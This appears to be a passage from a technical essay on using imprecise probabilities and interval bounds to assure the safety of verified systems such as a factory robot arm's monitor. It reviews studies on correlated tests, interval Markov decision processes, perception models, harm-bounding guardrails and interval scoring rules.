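As a result, if an assessor gives even a small probability to positive correlation between tests and none to perfection, the worst-case confidence in a small pfd rises at first as successes accumulate, then falls to zero. An imperfect monitor would eventually fail an independent test, however small its pfd, but perfectly correlated tests may never reveal a failure, so a long enough clean record favours perfect correlation over independence.

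Possible perfection prevents the collapse. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, θ is the probability of perfection, φ the probability of positive correlation and b the pfd that the assessor wants to claim. After endless successes, only a perfect monitor and a perfectly correlated one with a pfd just above b are left to explain the record. Their weights are θ and (1 − b)φ, so the worst-case confidence in b approaches

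θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

With θ = 0.9, φ = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.947; if φ were 0.01, it would be about 0.989. No further testing can improve on these figures.

Even a small suspicion that test results are correlated can greatly weaken the bound. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples without possible perfection, 100,000 successful tests support 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.000047 if the assessor is sure the tests were independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a 0.35% probability, the same tests support only a bound of 0.1. Suspecting negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference when there are no failures.

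A few failures can even help, because a series with both failures and successes can't be perfectly correlated. If the suspicion of correlation was weak to begin with, a long enough run of later successes can then bring confidence in the bound close to certainty, though this may take an enormous number of tests.

Salako and Zhao give ordinary reasons why something like perfect correlation could occur. The test cases may all be too easy, the procedure that generates them may systematically miss the inputs that cause failures, or the oracle may not detect failures. In each case, running more tests of the same kind can't correct the mistake.

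### When the specification is in doubt

A wrong specification can have this effect. Suppose it allows the robot arm 0.5 metres to stop, but people working nearby need it to stop within 0.3 metres. If the engineers take their tests' pass mark from the specification, a monitor that stops the arm in 0.4 metres passes every time, and the ten-thousandth pass is no more informative than the first. Tests can also miss model errors, for example if the factory uses light tools throughout the test and heavy ones afterwards.

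Let a be the probability that the verification is adequate, and let q be the probability that an inadequately verified monitor would pass all the tests. If an adequately verified one is practically certain to pass, then

P(adequate | all tests passed) = a / (a + (1 − a)q)

When the tests can't detect the mistake, q is 1 and the result is still a. The robot's assessors put adequacy at 0.98 or more, so in the worst case their doubt is still 0.02 after a million such tests. With no cap on the harm an inadequately verified monitor might do, the upper bound also stays at about 0.02, four times the operator's target of 0.005.

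To meet the target without a cap, adequacy must rise to about 0.995, so q can be no more than about 0.25. Even endless testing can't reduce q below the share of the doubt that concerns mistakes the tests can't reveal. If that share is half, adequacy can't rise above 0.99. The assessors can use testing to meet the target only if they can argue that at least three quarters of the doubt concerns mistakes the tests would reveal.

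This also limits how much a proof can contribute to the 0.9 probability of perfection, because a monitor that meets a wrong specification isn't perfect. The argument that 160 demands are enough for a possibly perfect monitor also rests on the assumption of a perfect oracle. If the oracle shares the specification's mistake, those demands provide almost no evidence of safety.

Different tests would be more useful than repeating the same ones. For example, the arm could carry the heaviest tool in the factory, and people who had no part in writing the specification could judge from a recording whether it would have hurt a dummy. One such trial may lower q more than 10,000 routine demands, because an inadequately verified monitor is much less likely to pass it.

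The calculation still starts with an exact number for a, which the assessors can't justify. Salako and Muhammad suggest that future versions of CBI could replace the exact probability of each interval with a range. The worst case for adequacy would then use only the lower end of the range, so the assessors would only have to defend "at least 0.98".

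## The case for carrying sets of probabilities through the model

Bayes' theorem accepts ranges as inputs, so an assessor who can defend only "at least 0.98" can still calculate with it. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, prove that the updated probability of a hypothesis rises with its prior probability and with the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and falls with the chance of seeing the evidence if it is false. Each end of the answer therefore comes from one end of each input. Suppose the probability of adequacy is between 0.98 and 0.999. An adequately verified monitor passes a trial with a heavy tool at least 99% of the time, and an inadequately verified one passes between 20% and 50% of the time. After a pass,

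lower P(adequate) = (0.98 × 0.99) / (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.990

upper P(adequate) = (0.999 × 1) / (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.2) ≈ 0.9998

But this leaves the ranges outside the proof. The verified model still uses a single probability that dust covers a sensor, and any doubt about that probability goes into one overall judgement about adequacy, along with every other doubt.

The alternative is to put the ranges into the model and prove the theorem for every distribution they allow. If the model allows dust to cover a sensor between 0.1% and 1% of the time, the proof still holds when the true figure turns out to be 0.7%. The proof already covers model error of this kind, so people don't have to estimate it afterward.

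### Interval Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model with a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each of these probabilities instead. If l and u are the lower and upper limits for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, the model allows every distribution p with

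l(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every s′, and Σ p(s′) = 1

Each state and action has its own credal set. The designers want to know the largest probability of harm that any choice of distributions from these sets could produce. The usual approach is to imagine an adversary who picks the distribution at every step to make the system fail.

Robust value iteration finds the answer by working backwards. Let Vₖ(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching a harmful state within k steps from s. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 in harmful states and 0 everywhere else. Harmful states keep the value 1, and for every other state

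Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed p of Σ p(s′) × Vₖ(s′) ]

The minimum is over actions because the controller chooses them. If the actions represent things the controller can't influence, such as where a person walks, a cautious verifier takes the maximum over them as well.

Finding the worst p is easy. The adversary first gives every successor its lower limit, because the model requires at least that much. Some probability is left over. The adversary gives as much of it as possible to the most harmful successor, up to that successor's upper limit, then moves on to the next most harmful, and continues until nothing is left. Suppose a person steps towards the robot arm and the model allows three outcomes (the figures are invented):

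| Next state | Allowed probability | Chance of harm from there | Adversary's choice | Most favourable choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm hits the person | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Arm slows down | 0.005 to 0.045 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| Arm stops | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The lower limits add up to 0.956, which leaves 0.044 to distribute. The adversary adds 0.009 to the collision, bringing it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.035 to the slow arm. The worst-case probability of harm is 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.018. Using both upper limits would have given 0.019, but no distribution allows that, since the three probabilities would add up to more than 1. Going through the list in the opposite order gives the lower bound, 0.0028.

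For a longer calculation, suppose the monitor has to get through ten steps, and at each one it fails with a probability q between 0.001 and 0.01. The backward step becomes

Vₖ₊₁ = q + (1 − q) × Vₖ

This increases with q, so the adversary chooses 0.01 every time and the upper bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The lower bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.010. An engineer who picked 0.003 as a reasonable middle value would report 0.030, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that the true probability could be three times as high.

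### Does the unknown stay the same?

Whether q is one fixed unknown number or changes from step to step makes a large difference in some models, but it makes none in the ten-step example, because the worst value there is always 0.01.

Suppose a gate beside the robot has an unreliable latch. In the first step the latch must catch, to keep people out while the arm swings. In the second it must not catch, so that anyone inside can leave. Each time, the latch catches with probability θ, which is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If θ is the same in both steps, the probability of getting through safely is

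θ × (1 − θ)

This has a lower bound of 0.09, when θ is 0.1 or 0.9, and an upper bound of 0.25, when θ is 0.5. If θ may change between the steps, the probability is θ₁ × (1 − θ₂). The worst combination is 0.1 followed by 0.9, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The best is 0.9 followed by 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Robust value iteration gives the wider answer because the adversary chooses θ again at every step. The narrower answer requires maximising and minimising over θ for the whole sequence at once, which is usually harder. Trying only the two ends of the range would wrongly suggest that the answer is exact, because both ends give 0.09.

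Both calculations also assume that, once the values of θ are given, what the latch does in the first step has no influence on the second. Without that assumption the bounds are wider still:

| What the modeller assumes about the latch | Probability of getting through safely |
| --- | --- |
| Same θ in both steps, outcomes independent given θ | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| θ may change, outcomes independent given both values | 0.01 to 0.81 |
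| Each step's overall probability is in the range, any dependence | 0 to 0.90 |

Letting two unknown parameters vary independently therefore widens the bounds, while treating two chance events as independent narrows them. A modeller can use the bounds of 0.01 and 0.81 without assuming independent outcomes, but must then show that the range from 0.1 to 0.9 still holds both after the latch has just caught and after it has just failed to catch.

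Whether to treat θ as fixed or changing depends on what causes the uncertainty. A worn latch has roughly the same θ all day, while one that sticks in the cold may have a different θ every hour. Most mistakes in a specification stay constant, since a wrong stopping distance is wrong at every step. Letting θ change is the safer default because the wider bounds always contain the narrower ones, but the extra width can make a safe system look unacceptable. Here the interval is five times as wide entirely because the model lets θ change, though perhaps nobody believes the latch behaves that way.

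### Emergency braking

Two studies from 2025 estimate the intervals from data for systems that use neural networks for perception, where no one can write down a formula for the network's mistakes.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study a car that should brake automatically for a stationary obstacle. They know how the car and its brakes behave, so they model those parts conventionally. To model the camera and the detection network, they need the probability that the network detects the obstacle at each distance.

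They divide the distance into bins and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each. They then use each count to compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard interval for an unknown proportion whose chance of containing the true value is at least the stated confidence level. They divide the permitted error probability equally among the bins because all the intervals have to be right at once. With 40 bins and 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.875% confidence.

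This interval covers the average detection rate in a bin, but the network may do better at the near edge than at the far edge. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much the curve rises or falls inside each bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. Smaller bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

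They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To build the model, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 images. Then they tested the braking system in 500 runs, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, which puts the true probability of a collision between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

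The bounds from their full method contained that whole range at every bin width they tried. Without the extra widening, the bounds were right only when the bins were small. The results of an earlier method, which used a single estimated detection rate for each bin, did not contain the true probability at any width. This is good evidence for intervals, because the single estimates came from the same large set of images and still led to wrong results for the car.

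The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures at least as much variation inside each bin as there really is, and Cleaveland and colleagues say only that this largely held in their experiments. Clopper–Pearson intervals also require independent trials. At this rate, each run contributes eight or nine images to a five-metre bin, and those images will look much alike, so the intervals may be narrower than the data justify, though the added widening may well make up for this. The car crashes two times in three, which makes it easy to test whether the bounds are correct, but 500 runs couldn't check a claim that a monitor fails once in 10,000 demands.

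### Separate numbers for the model, the system and the setting

A bound can be right for the place where engineers collected the data and wrong for the place where the system ends up. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal with this by reporting a separate number for each kind of doubt:

| Quantity | What it describes |
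| --- | --- |
| Abstraction confidence, 1 − α | How reliably the procedure produces intervals that contain the true probabilities where the data came from |
| Safety chance, 1 − β | The lowest probability of success that any distribution in the intervals allows |
| Conformance confidence, 1 − γ | The probability, after seeing data from a new setting, that the new setting's distribution is also inside the intervals |

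The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. For a new setting, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α. Peper and colleagues calculate 1 − γ by updating a uniform prior over the probabilities in each state on the new data, drawing samples from the posterior and counting how many fall inside the intervals.

One of their test systems is a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the target is. They divided the agent's surroundings into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. At 95% abstraction confidence, the model checker PRISM calculated a safety probability of at least 0.69 from the starting corner and at least 0.84 from a point much nearer the target.

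They then collected data from settings where the noise had a constant bias. In four unbiased settings, the agent always succeeded, and conformance confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten settings with a large bias, the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 51%, and conformance confidence was zero in all ten. This separation is impressive, but they left out smaller biases, which are likely to appear first as a factory drifts, because they couldn't say for certain whether those settings belonged inside or outside the model.

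Their other system is a small car that must build up speed to climb a hill and estimates its position from noisy pictures. From two positions fairly near the top, the probability of safety was 0.9991. The model has only two variables, position and speed, but it needed about 23,000 transitions and five minutes to build. Peper and colleagues name scale as their main limitation.

The three numbers trade off against each other. Higher abstraction confidence widens the intervals, which makes a new setting more likely to fit inside them but also gives the adversary more freedom and lowers the safety chance. The choice of tiles matters even more. In a separate test on the first system, with the same agent and 95% abstraction confidence throughout, the safety chance was 0.036 with tiles one unit wide and 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide. A low bound may therefore reflect a coarse model more than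 a dangerous system, and a regulator who sees 0.036 should ask for a finer model before rejecting the system.

The reported conformance figures are medians over all the states, which is a serious weakness because the formal guarantee requires every state's probabilities to be inside their intervals at the same time. Each state is updated separately, so if ten states each conform with probability 0.78, the probability that all ten do is 0.78¹⁰, or about 0.08, and the model has hundreds of states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data lower the minimum. The median works well for detecting a changed setting, but it can't replace 1 − γ in the theorem. Requiring every state to conform is still stricter than safety needs, since a small departure in a state that the agent rarely visits would hardly affect the result.

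### Imprecise neural networks

Systems with dozens of variables have too many states to list in a table. In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024) treat such a system as a black box and learn upper and lower limits on its performance.

The researchers train three neural networks to predict how well the system will do from a given starting state. The highest and lowest predictions are the upper and lower estimates. A verification tool called Sherlock searches for the starting state where the networks disagree most. The researchers then run the simulator near that state and retrain the networks on the enlarged data. They repeat these steps 20 times.

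The guarantee covers a family of distributions over starting states, an ε-contamination class built around the regions they explored. Training uses a penalty β on the width of the interval. At the optimum, the average amount by which the true performance exceeds the upper estimate is at most β/2, even under the worst distribution in the family, and the same is true of the average shortfall below the lower estimate. Dutta and colleagues then add a margin of λβ at each end. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average,

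P(performance above the upper limit) ≤ (β/2) / (λβ) = 1/(2λ)

The lower limit works the same way, so performance falls outside the interval with probability at most 1/λ. Setting λ to 20 gives 95% coverage.

On ten simulated robots with between 4 and 47 input variables, more than 99% of 20,000 test runs were above the guaranteed lower limit. Dutta and colleagues also compared their intervals with conformal prediction, a popular method that assumes the test cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. When the test distribution differed, conformal prediction's coverage sometimes fell below its 95% target, to as low as 91% for one robot, while theirs stayed at or above 99%. But their intervals were often much wider. For a simple balancing pole, the width was about 0.04, compared with 0.001 for conformal prediction, although for a hopping robot their intervals were slightly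 narrower.

The theorem assumes that the true distribution is in the family and that training has reached the optimum, which nobody can normally confirm for a neural network. The tests also used starting states spread evenly over the whole range, which is only one distribution in the family. They show that the method still works after that change, but they didn't include a search for the distribution on which it would perform worst.

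### Programs that mix chance with unresolved choice

Writing large models of this kind by hand invites mistakes, especially about which unknowns are the same. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a small programming language that keeps track of the unknowns, based on a theory Liell-Cock and Staton published in 2025. A program in this language can flip an ordinary coin, whose bias is known, or a "Knightian" coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The name comes from Knightian uncertainty, which, unlike Bayesian uncertainty, can't be expressed as a probability.

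The first robot example is an interval Markov decision process. A robot has to make two moves, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program calculates the result for each combination of the extremes, which gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 that the robot reaches its goal.

The hard part of designing such a language is deciding what an unresolved choice may depend on. Suppose a person approaches the robot arm from the left or the right with equal probability, and the monitor has a blind spot on one side, but nobody knows which. If the blind spot was there before the person arrived, the probability that they approach on the blind side is one half, whichever side it is on. If whatever determines the blind spot can react to the person, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. In the standard treatment of sets of distributions, a later choice may depend on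 an earlier coin flip, so swapping two lines of a program can change the answer from one half to the vacuous interval [0, 1].

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every unknown a name. Choices with different names can't influence each other, so the order of the lines doesn't matter. Choices with the same name share one unknown bias. In one of their examples, a fair coin selects one of two branches. The first contains an unresolved choice between red and green, and the second contains one between red and blue. Green scores 10, blue scores −10 and red scores nothing. If both choices have the same name, green and blue are always equally likely and the expected score is 0. If they have different names, the expected score can be anywhere from −5 to 5.

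Unknowns can also turn out not to matter. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with a goat behind it and offers a switch to the remaining door. When both of the other doors hide goats, the host may prefer to open one of them, and the program leaves that preference unspecified. It still computes a probability of exactly two thirds that switching wins. This proves that the host's preference doesn't affect the result, which assuming a single preference couldn't do.

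The language rejects a program that uses the same name twice in one run, because the repeated name could mean two things. For the unreliable latch, it could mean that the latch does the same thing both times, so the chance of getting through safely is 0, or that the second use is a fresh attempt with the same θ, so the chance is 0.09 to 0.25. A modeller therefore can't write the fixed-θ version directly, even though it describes many specification errors well. Renaming one of the choices makes the program acceptable but gives the wider answer.

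Exact answers also take a lot of computation, because the program has to try 2ᵏ combinations for k unknowns. Four unknowns need 16 combinations and 30 need about a billion. A faster method passes intervals through the whole calculation once. Its bounds always contain the true answer, but it treats each appearance of the same unknown as a separate unknown, so it gives −5 to 5 for the example where the true answer is 0.

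ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to verify systems against imprecise probabilistic models, helped fund this language. Such models need to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where there is a basis for assigning probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where there isn't. The language has about 1,200 lines of code and handles only models with finitely many outcomes, so it needs much more work before anyone could use it on a factory or a power grid.

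### Taking the worst plausible theory

A set of models can consist of complete theories about the world rather than intervals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a set of such theories, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. They want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the true probability of harm might be too high, even though the true theory is unknown.

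They rank the theories by their probability after seeing the data. A theory stays in the plausible set if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest prediction from any theory in the set. For example, with invented figures:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Predicted chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
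| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 |

An ordinary Bayesian averages the predictions and gets about 0.015. With α at 0.01, theory D stays in and the bound is 0.5. Raising α to 0.05 removes theory D and lowers the bound to 0.05. Raising it to 0.1 also removes theory C, and the bound, though meant to be cautious, falls to 0.002, well below the Bayesian average.

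The cut-off α therefore needs a principled value, and Bengio and colleagues show how to choose one. If the true theory had prior probability P* and α is less than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set, however much data arrives. While it is in the set, the bound can't be lower than the true probability of harm. The key assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. Even then, nobody knows P*, so the user has to guess how small α should be.

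They tested the guardrail on a simulated game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward sets off an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 theories with equal prior probability, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it seldom blocked anything, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the ordinary Bayesian average. The theorem is sound, but in this game the values of α that gave useful behaviour were far above those the guarantee requires.

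*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines averaging and worst cases in one agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose surroundings are too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. The agent averages over possibilities that have weights, takes the worst case over those that don't, and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. When it learns something, it also records the value at stake in the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

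In their main experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000 points. Regret measures how much worse the agent does than someone who knows everything about the world. These are the medians:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
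| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent performs as well as a well-informed Bayesian in dangerous worlds without needing the right prior. In safe worlds, its caution leads it to choose the worse machine on almost every turn, about 99 times for a regret of 39.6.

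The comparison with the badly informed Bayesian is less decisive than it looks. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off about 1% of the time, so playing the trapped machine loses about 10 points on average, against a gain of 0.4 from its better payout. A Bayesian who knows which machine pays more should avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world is above about 4%. The experiment shows the danger of being almost certain that there is no trap, but it doesn't test a Bayesian with a moderate prior. The infra-Bayesian agent also had a large advantage because Aryal and colleagues had included the risky world among its possibilities, and its guarantee doesn't cover a trap outside that set.

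### When the true model is outside the set

All of these methods are open to the same objection. The theorem holds for every model in the set, but someone still has to judge whether the real system is among them. A critic can ask why anyone should trust the endpoints of an interval more than the single probability it replaced.

One reply is that a range is easier to get right. An engineer who would be foolish to insist that dust covers the sensor exactly 0.4% of the time may have good grounds for saying that it does so less than 1% of the time. Let v be the worst-case probability of harm inside the set and ε the probability that the real system lies outside it. If harm is certain outside the set, the upper bound is v × (1 − ε) + ε, as with ε-contamination. Widening the set raises v and lowers ε. With invented figures for the robot's monitor, whose operator accepts at most 0.005:

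| What the theorem covers | Worst case inside, v | Probability of being outside, ε | Upper bound on harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single distribution | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Moderate intervals | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Very wide intervals | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

With moderate intervals, the monitor meets the target even though the theorem's guarantee is a thousand times weaker than that of the proof for a single distribution. That proof fails to meet the target because nearly all the risk is in the 2% it doesn't cover. This is the best argument for carrying sets through the model. Using sets doesn't remove the need to judge ε, and reporting only v omits three quarters of the bound in the middle row.

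Widening the intervals does not reduce the part of ε that comes from a wrong specification, because the intervals describe how likely the system is to move between states, and a wrong specification is a mistake about which states count as safe. Engineers can sometimes handle that doubt with a set of possible requirements. If they are unsure whether people need the arm to stop within 0.3 or 0.5 metres, they can prove that it stops within 0.3, which satisfies both. This works only when one version of the requirement implies the others, so it wouldn't help if they were unsure whether the gate's latch ought to catch.

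Sets of probabilities also can't account for transitions missing from the model. In Cleaveland and colleagues' definition, a transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible in every member of the set, because the checking algorithms they use need a fixed list of possible transitions. Peper and colleagues' definition allows a lower bound of zero, but a transition must still be on the list to have an interval. If the designers of the Castle Bravo test had put generous ranges on every reaction in their model, they would have predicted a wider range of yields, but the model would still have left out the lithium-7 reaction.

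## Are bounds more honest than a single number?

Suppose a factory operator has two verified monitors, and assessors give each a 0.99 probability of having the right specification. The first monitor's developers have written 1,000 similar specifications, and years of use have exposed errors in ten of them. The second monitor predicts where people will walk. Nobody had written a specification for this kind of monitor before, and the assessors gave 0.99 because the form required a number.

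An operator who sees only the single numbers will treat the monitors alike. If specification error is the only doubt left, and a wrong specification leads to harm a tenth of the time, each monitor has a probability of harm of about 0.001, which meets the operator's target of 0.005. Assessors who could give bounds might say 0.98 to 0.995 for the first monitor and 0.6 to 1 for the second. The upper bounds on the probability of harm are then 0.002 and 0.04, so only the first monitor meets the target.

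### Belief as definite as the evidence

Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with balance, which is how strongly the evidence favours one side. The two monitors have the same balance but very different weights, and a single number records only the balance.

People who defend bounds as more honest think a belief should be only as definite as the evidence for it. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, sets out this view before attacking it. For example, a person might know that one coin is fair, but know only that a second coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. The philosopher James Joyce thinks it would be irrational for them to assign 0.5 to heads on the second coin, because they would be acting as if they had a reason to rule out the other chances. He thinks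 they should adopt the whole range instead.

Isaac Levi held that a person can think carefully and still refuse to give a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his reason, that sometimes "a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley similarly argued that when there is little information, even clever reasoning will not reveal a most probable hypothesis.

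The philosopher Franz Huber has a simple measure of how much the evidence leaves open:

share left open = 1 − (lower P(right) + lower P(wrong))

This is 1 − (0.98 + 0.005) = 0.015 for the first monitor and 1 − (0.6 + 0) = 0.4 for the second. It is always 0 for anyone with a single probability, because the probabilities of right and wrong add up to 1 however little that person knows.

A precise Bayesian can still distinguish the two monitors by using a distribution over the unknown error rate, but that means 0.99 alone leaves out something a reader needs. The second monitor's assessors also have no better basis for choosing a distribution than for choosing 0.99.

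A single distribution can also hide extreme outcomes. Suppose the robot arm's stopping time depends on two delays, each between 0 and 0.2 seconds, and people are in danger only if both delays are in the top tenth of that range. An analyst who treats all values as equally likely, and the delays as independent, will report a 1% chance of danger, but that figure comes entirely from those two assumptions. Bradley gives the example of a planner who averages over many climate models, concludes that sea level will rise moderately, and builds flood defences that can't cope with a large rise. He also admits that a range can be too wide to be useful, since no plan will work well across everything from an ice age to lethal heat.

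The width of an interval doesn't reliably measure the weight of evidence, though. Suppose two equally reliable reviewers each spend a year on a specification, and one concludes that it is almost certainly right, the other that it is almost certainly wrong. There is plenty of evidence, but the interval should be wide. Conversely, an assessor can give a symmetrical coin a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads before anyone has tossed it. So an assessor who gives bounds should also explain whether the width comes from missing or conflicting evidence, since the operator would respond differently to each.

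### Are the endpoints falsely precise?

One objection to bounds is that they replace one arbitrary number with two. An assessor who can't justify 0.99 may find it just as hard to justify an upper bound of 0.995, or a lower bound of 0.98 rather than 0.979. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the imprecise view faces the same worries about arbitrariness that were supposed to motivate it. She traces this to an idealisation in the view, and thinks that removing it effectively turns the view into a precise one on which people are uncertain about what to believe.

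Rounding down answers part of the objection. "At least 0.98" implies "at least 0.97", so an assessor who is unsure of the last digit can round down and still make a claim they believe. Rounding a single estimate from 0.99 to 0.98 makes a different claim, which is no easier to defend. Rounding a bound outward is a drawback only when the result is close to the target.

The rest of the objection is that if a set of probabilities is better than one probability, a set of sets might be better still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires. For example, an engineer can ignore the moon's gravity when calculating a cannonball's path, but not when predicting tides. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, prefers to combine a precise probability with an interval, treating them as two aspects of one vague belief. An assessor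 could then report a best guess of 0.99 alongside the range.

Another option is to give several intervals and rank them by confidence. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed an early version in 1982. They attach a degree of reliability to each probability distribution, and the decision-maker ignores every distribution whose reliability is below some threshold. In their tennis example, someone who knows that two players are evenly matched has good reason to give each a probability of about 0.5 of winning. Someone who knows that one player is far better, but not which one, should find probabilities near 0 and near 1 more reliable than those in the middle.

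Brian Hill later developed a theory in which the sets are nested, with the set for each confidence level containing the sets for all lower levels. The stakes of a decision determine how much confidence it requires, and therefore which set to use. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill applied this theory in 2017 to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which often attach a level of confidence to a range of probabilities. In 2013, for example, the IPCC judged with medium confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide was very unlikely to cause more than 6°C of eventual warming, where "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%.

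For the robot's monitor, three nested intervals might look like this (the figures are invented, and a wrong specification again leads to harm at most a tenth of the time):

| Confidence in the interval | Probability of specification error | Upper bound on harm | Target of 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.0015 | Met |
| Medium | 0.002 to 0.04 | 0.004 | Met |
| High | 0 to 0.12 | 0.012 | Not met |

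The narrowest interval relies on the team's past record. The middle one allows for this factory differing from earlier ones, and the widest allows for kinds of mistake that nobody has looked for. Medium confidence may be enough if the arm could only bruise someone, and the monitor passes at that level. It fails at high confidence, which the operator may want if the arm could kill.

This only partly answers the objection. The table has six endpoints instead of two, and somebody still has to decide what "medium" means. But the table shows how quickly the bound rises as the assessors drop their assumptions, which neither 0.99 nor a single interval can show. The assessors also only need to rank the intervals. If they gave numerical weights to all the distributions and averaged them, they would end up with a single probability again.

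### Why honest bounds are hard to reward

Weather services have long had a way to reward honest forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster a penalty based on the forecast and what then happens. It is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by misreporting their beliefs, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse whenever they misreport. The Brier score, the best-known example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected penalty is

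p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by setting q equal to p.

There is no equally good scoring rule for intervals. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, the work on a medical expert system, found that the literature on judging forecasts dealt only with precise ones, so it converted the experts' ranges into single numbers before applying the Brier score. If the single number is the midpoint, an assessor who reports 0 to 0.02 gets the same penalty as one who reports exactly 0.01, and so has no incentive to report the width honestly.

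Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule for interval forecasts is strictly proper if it gives each forecast a single real number, depends only on the interval and the outcome, and varies continuously with the interval's endpoints.

No continuous scoring rule for interval forecasts can be strictly proper. Such a rule gives an interval one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Suppose two different intervals have the same penalty if the event happens. If their other penalties are also equal, an assessor has no reason to prefer the honest one. If their other penalties differ, the interval with the lower one is never worse and sometimes better, so nobody has a reason to report the other. A strictly proper rule would therefore have to give every interval a different penalty for the event happening. But an interval has two endpoints that can vary independently,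 and any continuous formula that turns them into one number will give some different intervals the same result.

Rules for scoring intervals do exist for quantities that people can later measure. SIPTA's *IP Scoring Rules*, slides from a summer school on imprecise probability, include the interval score. For an interval from l to u and a measured value x, one version is

penalty = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

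Suppose an engineer predicts that the arm will stop within 0.30 to 0.40 metres and it takes 0.45. The penalty is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, so 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.60. If the engineer had predicted 0.25 to 0.50, the penalty would have been 0.25, because that interval is wider but contains the result.

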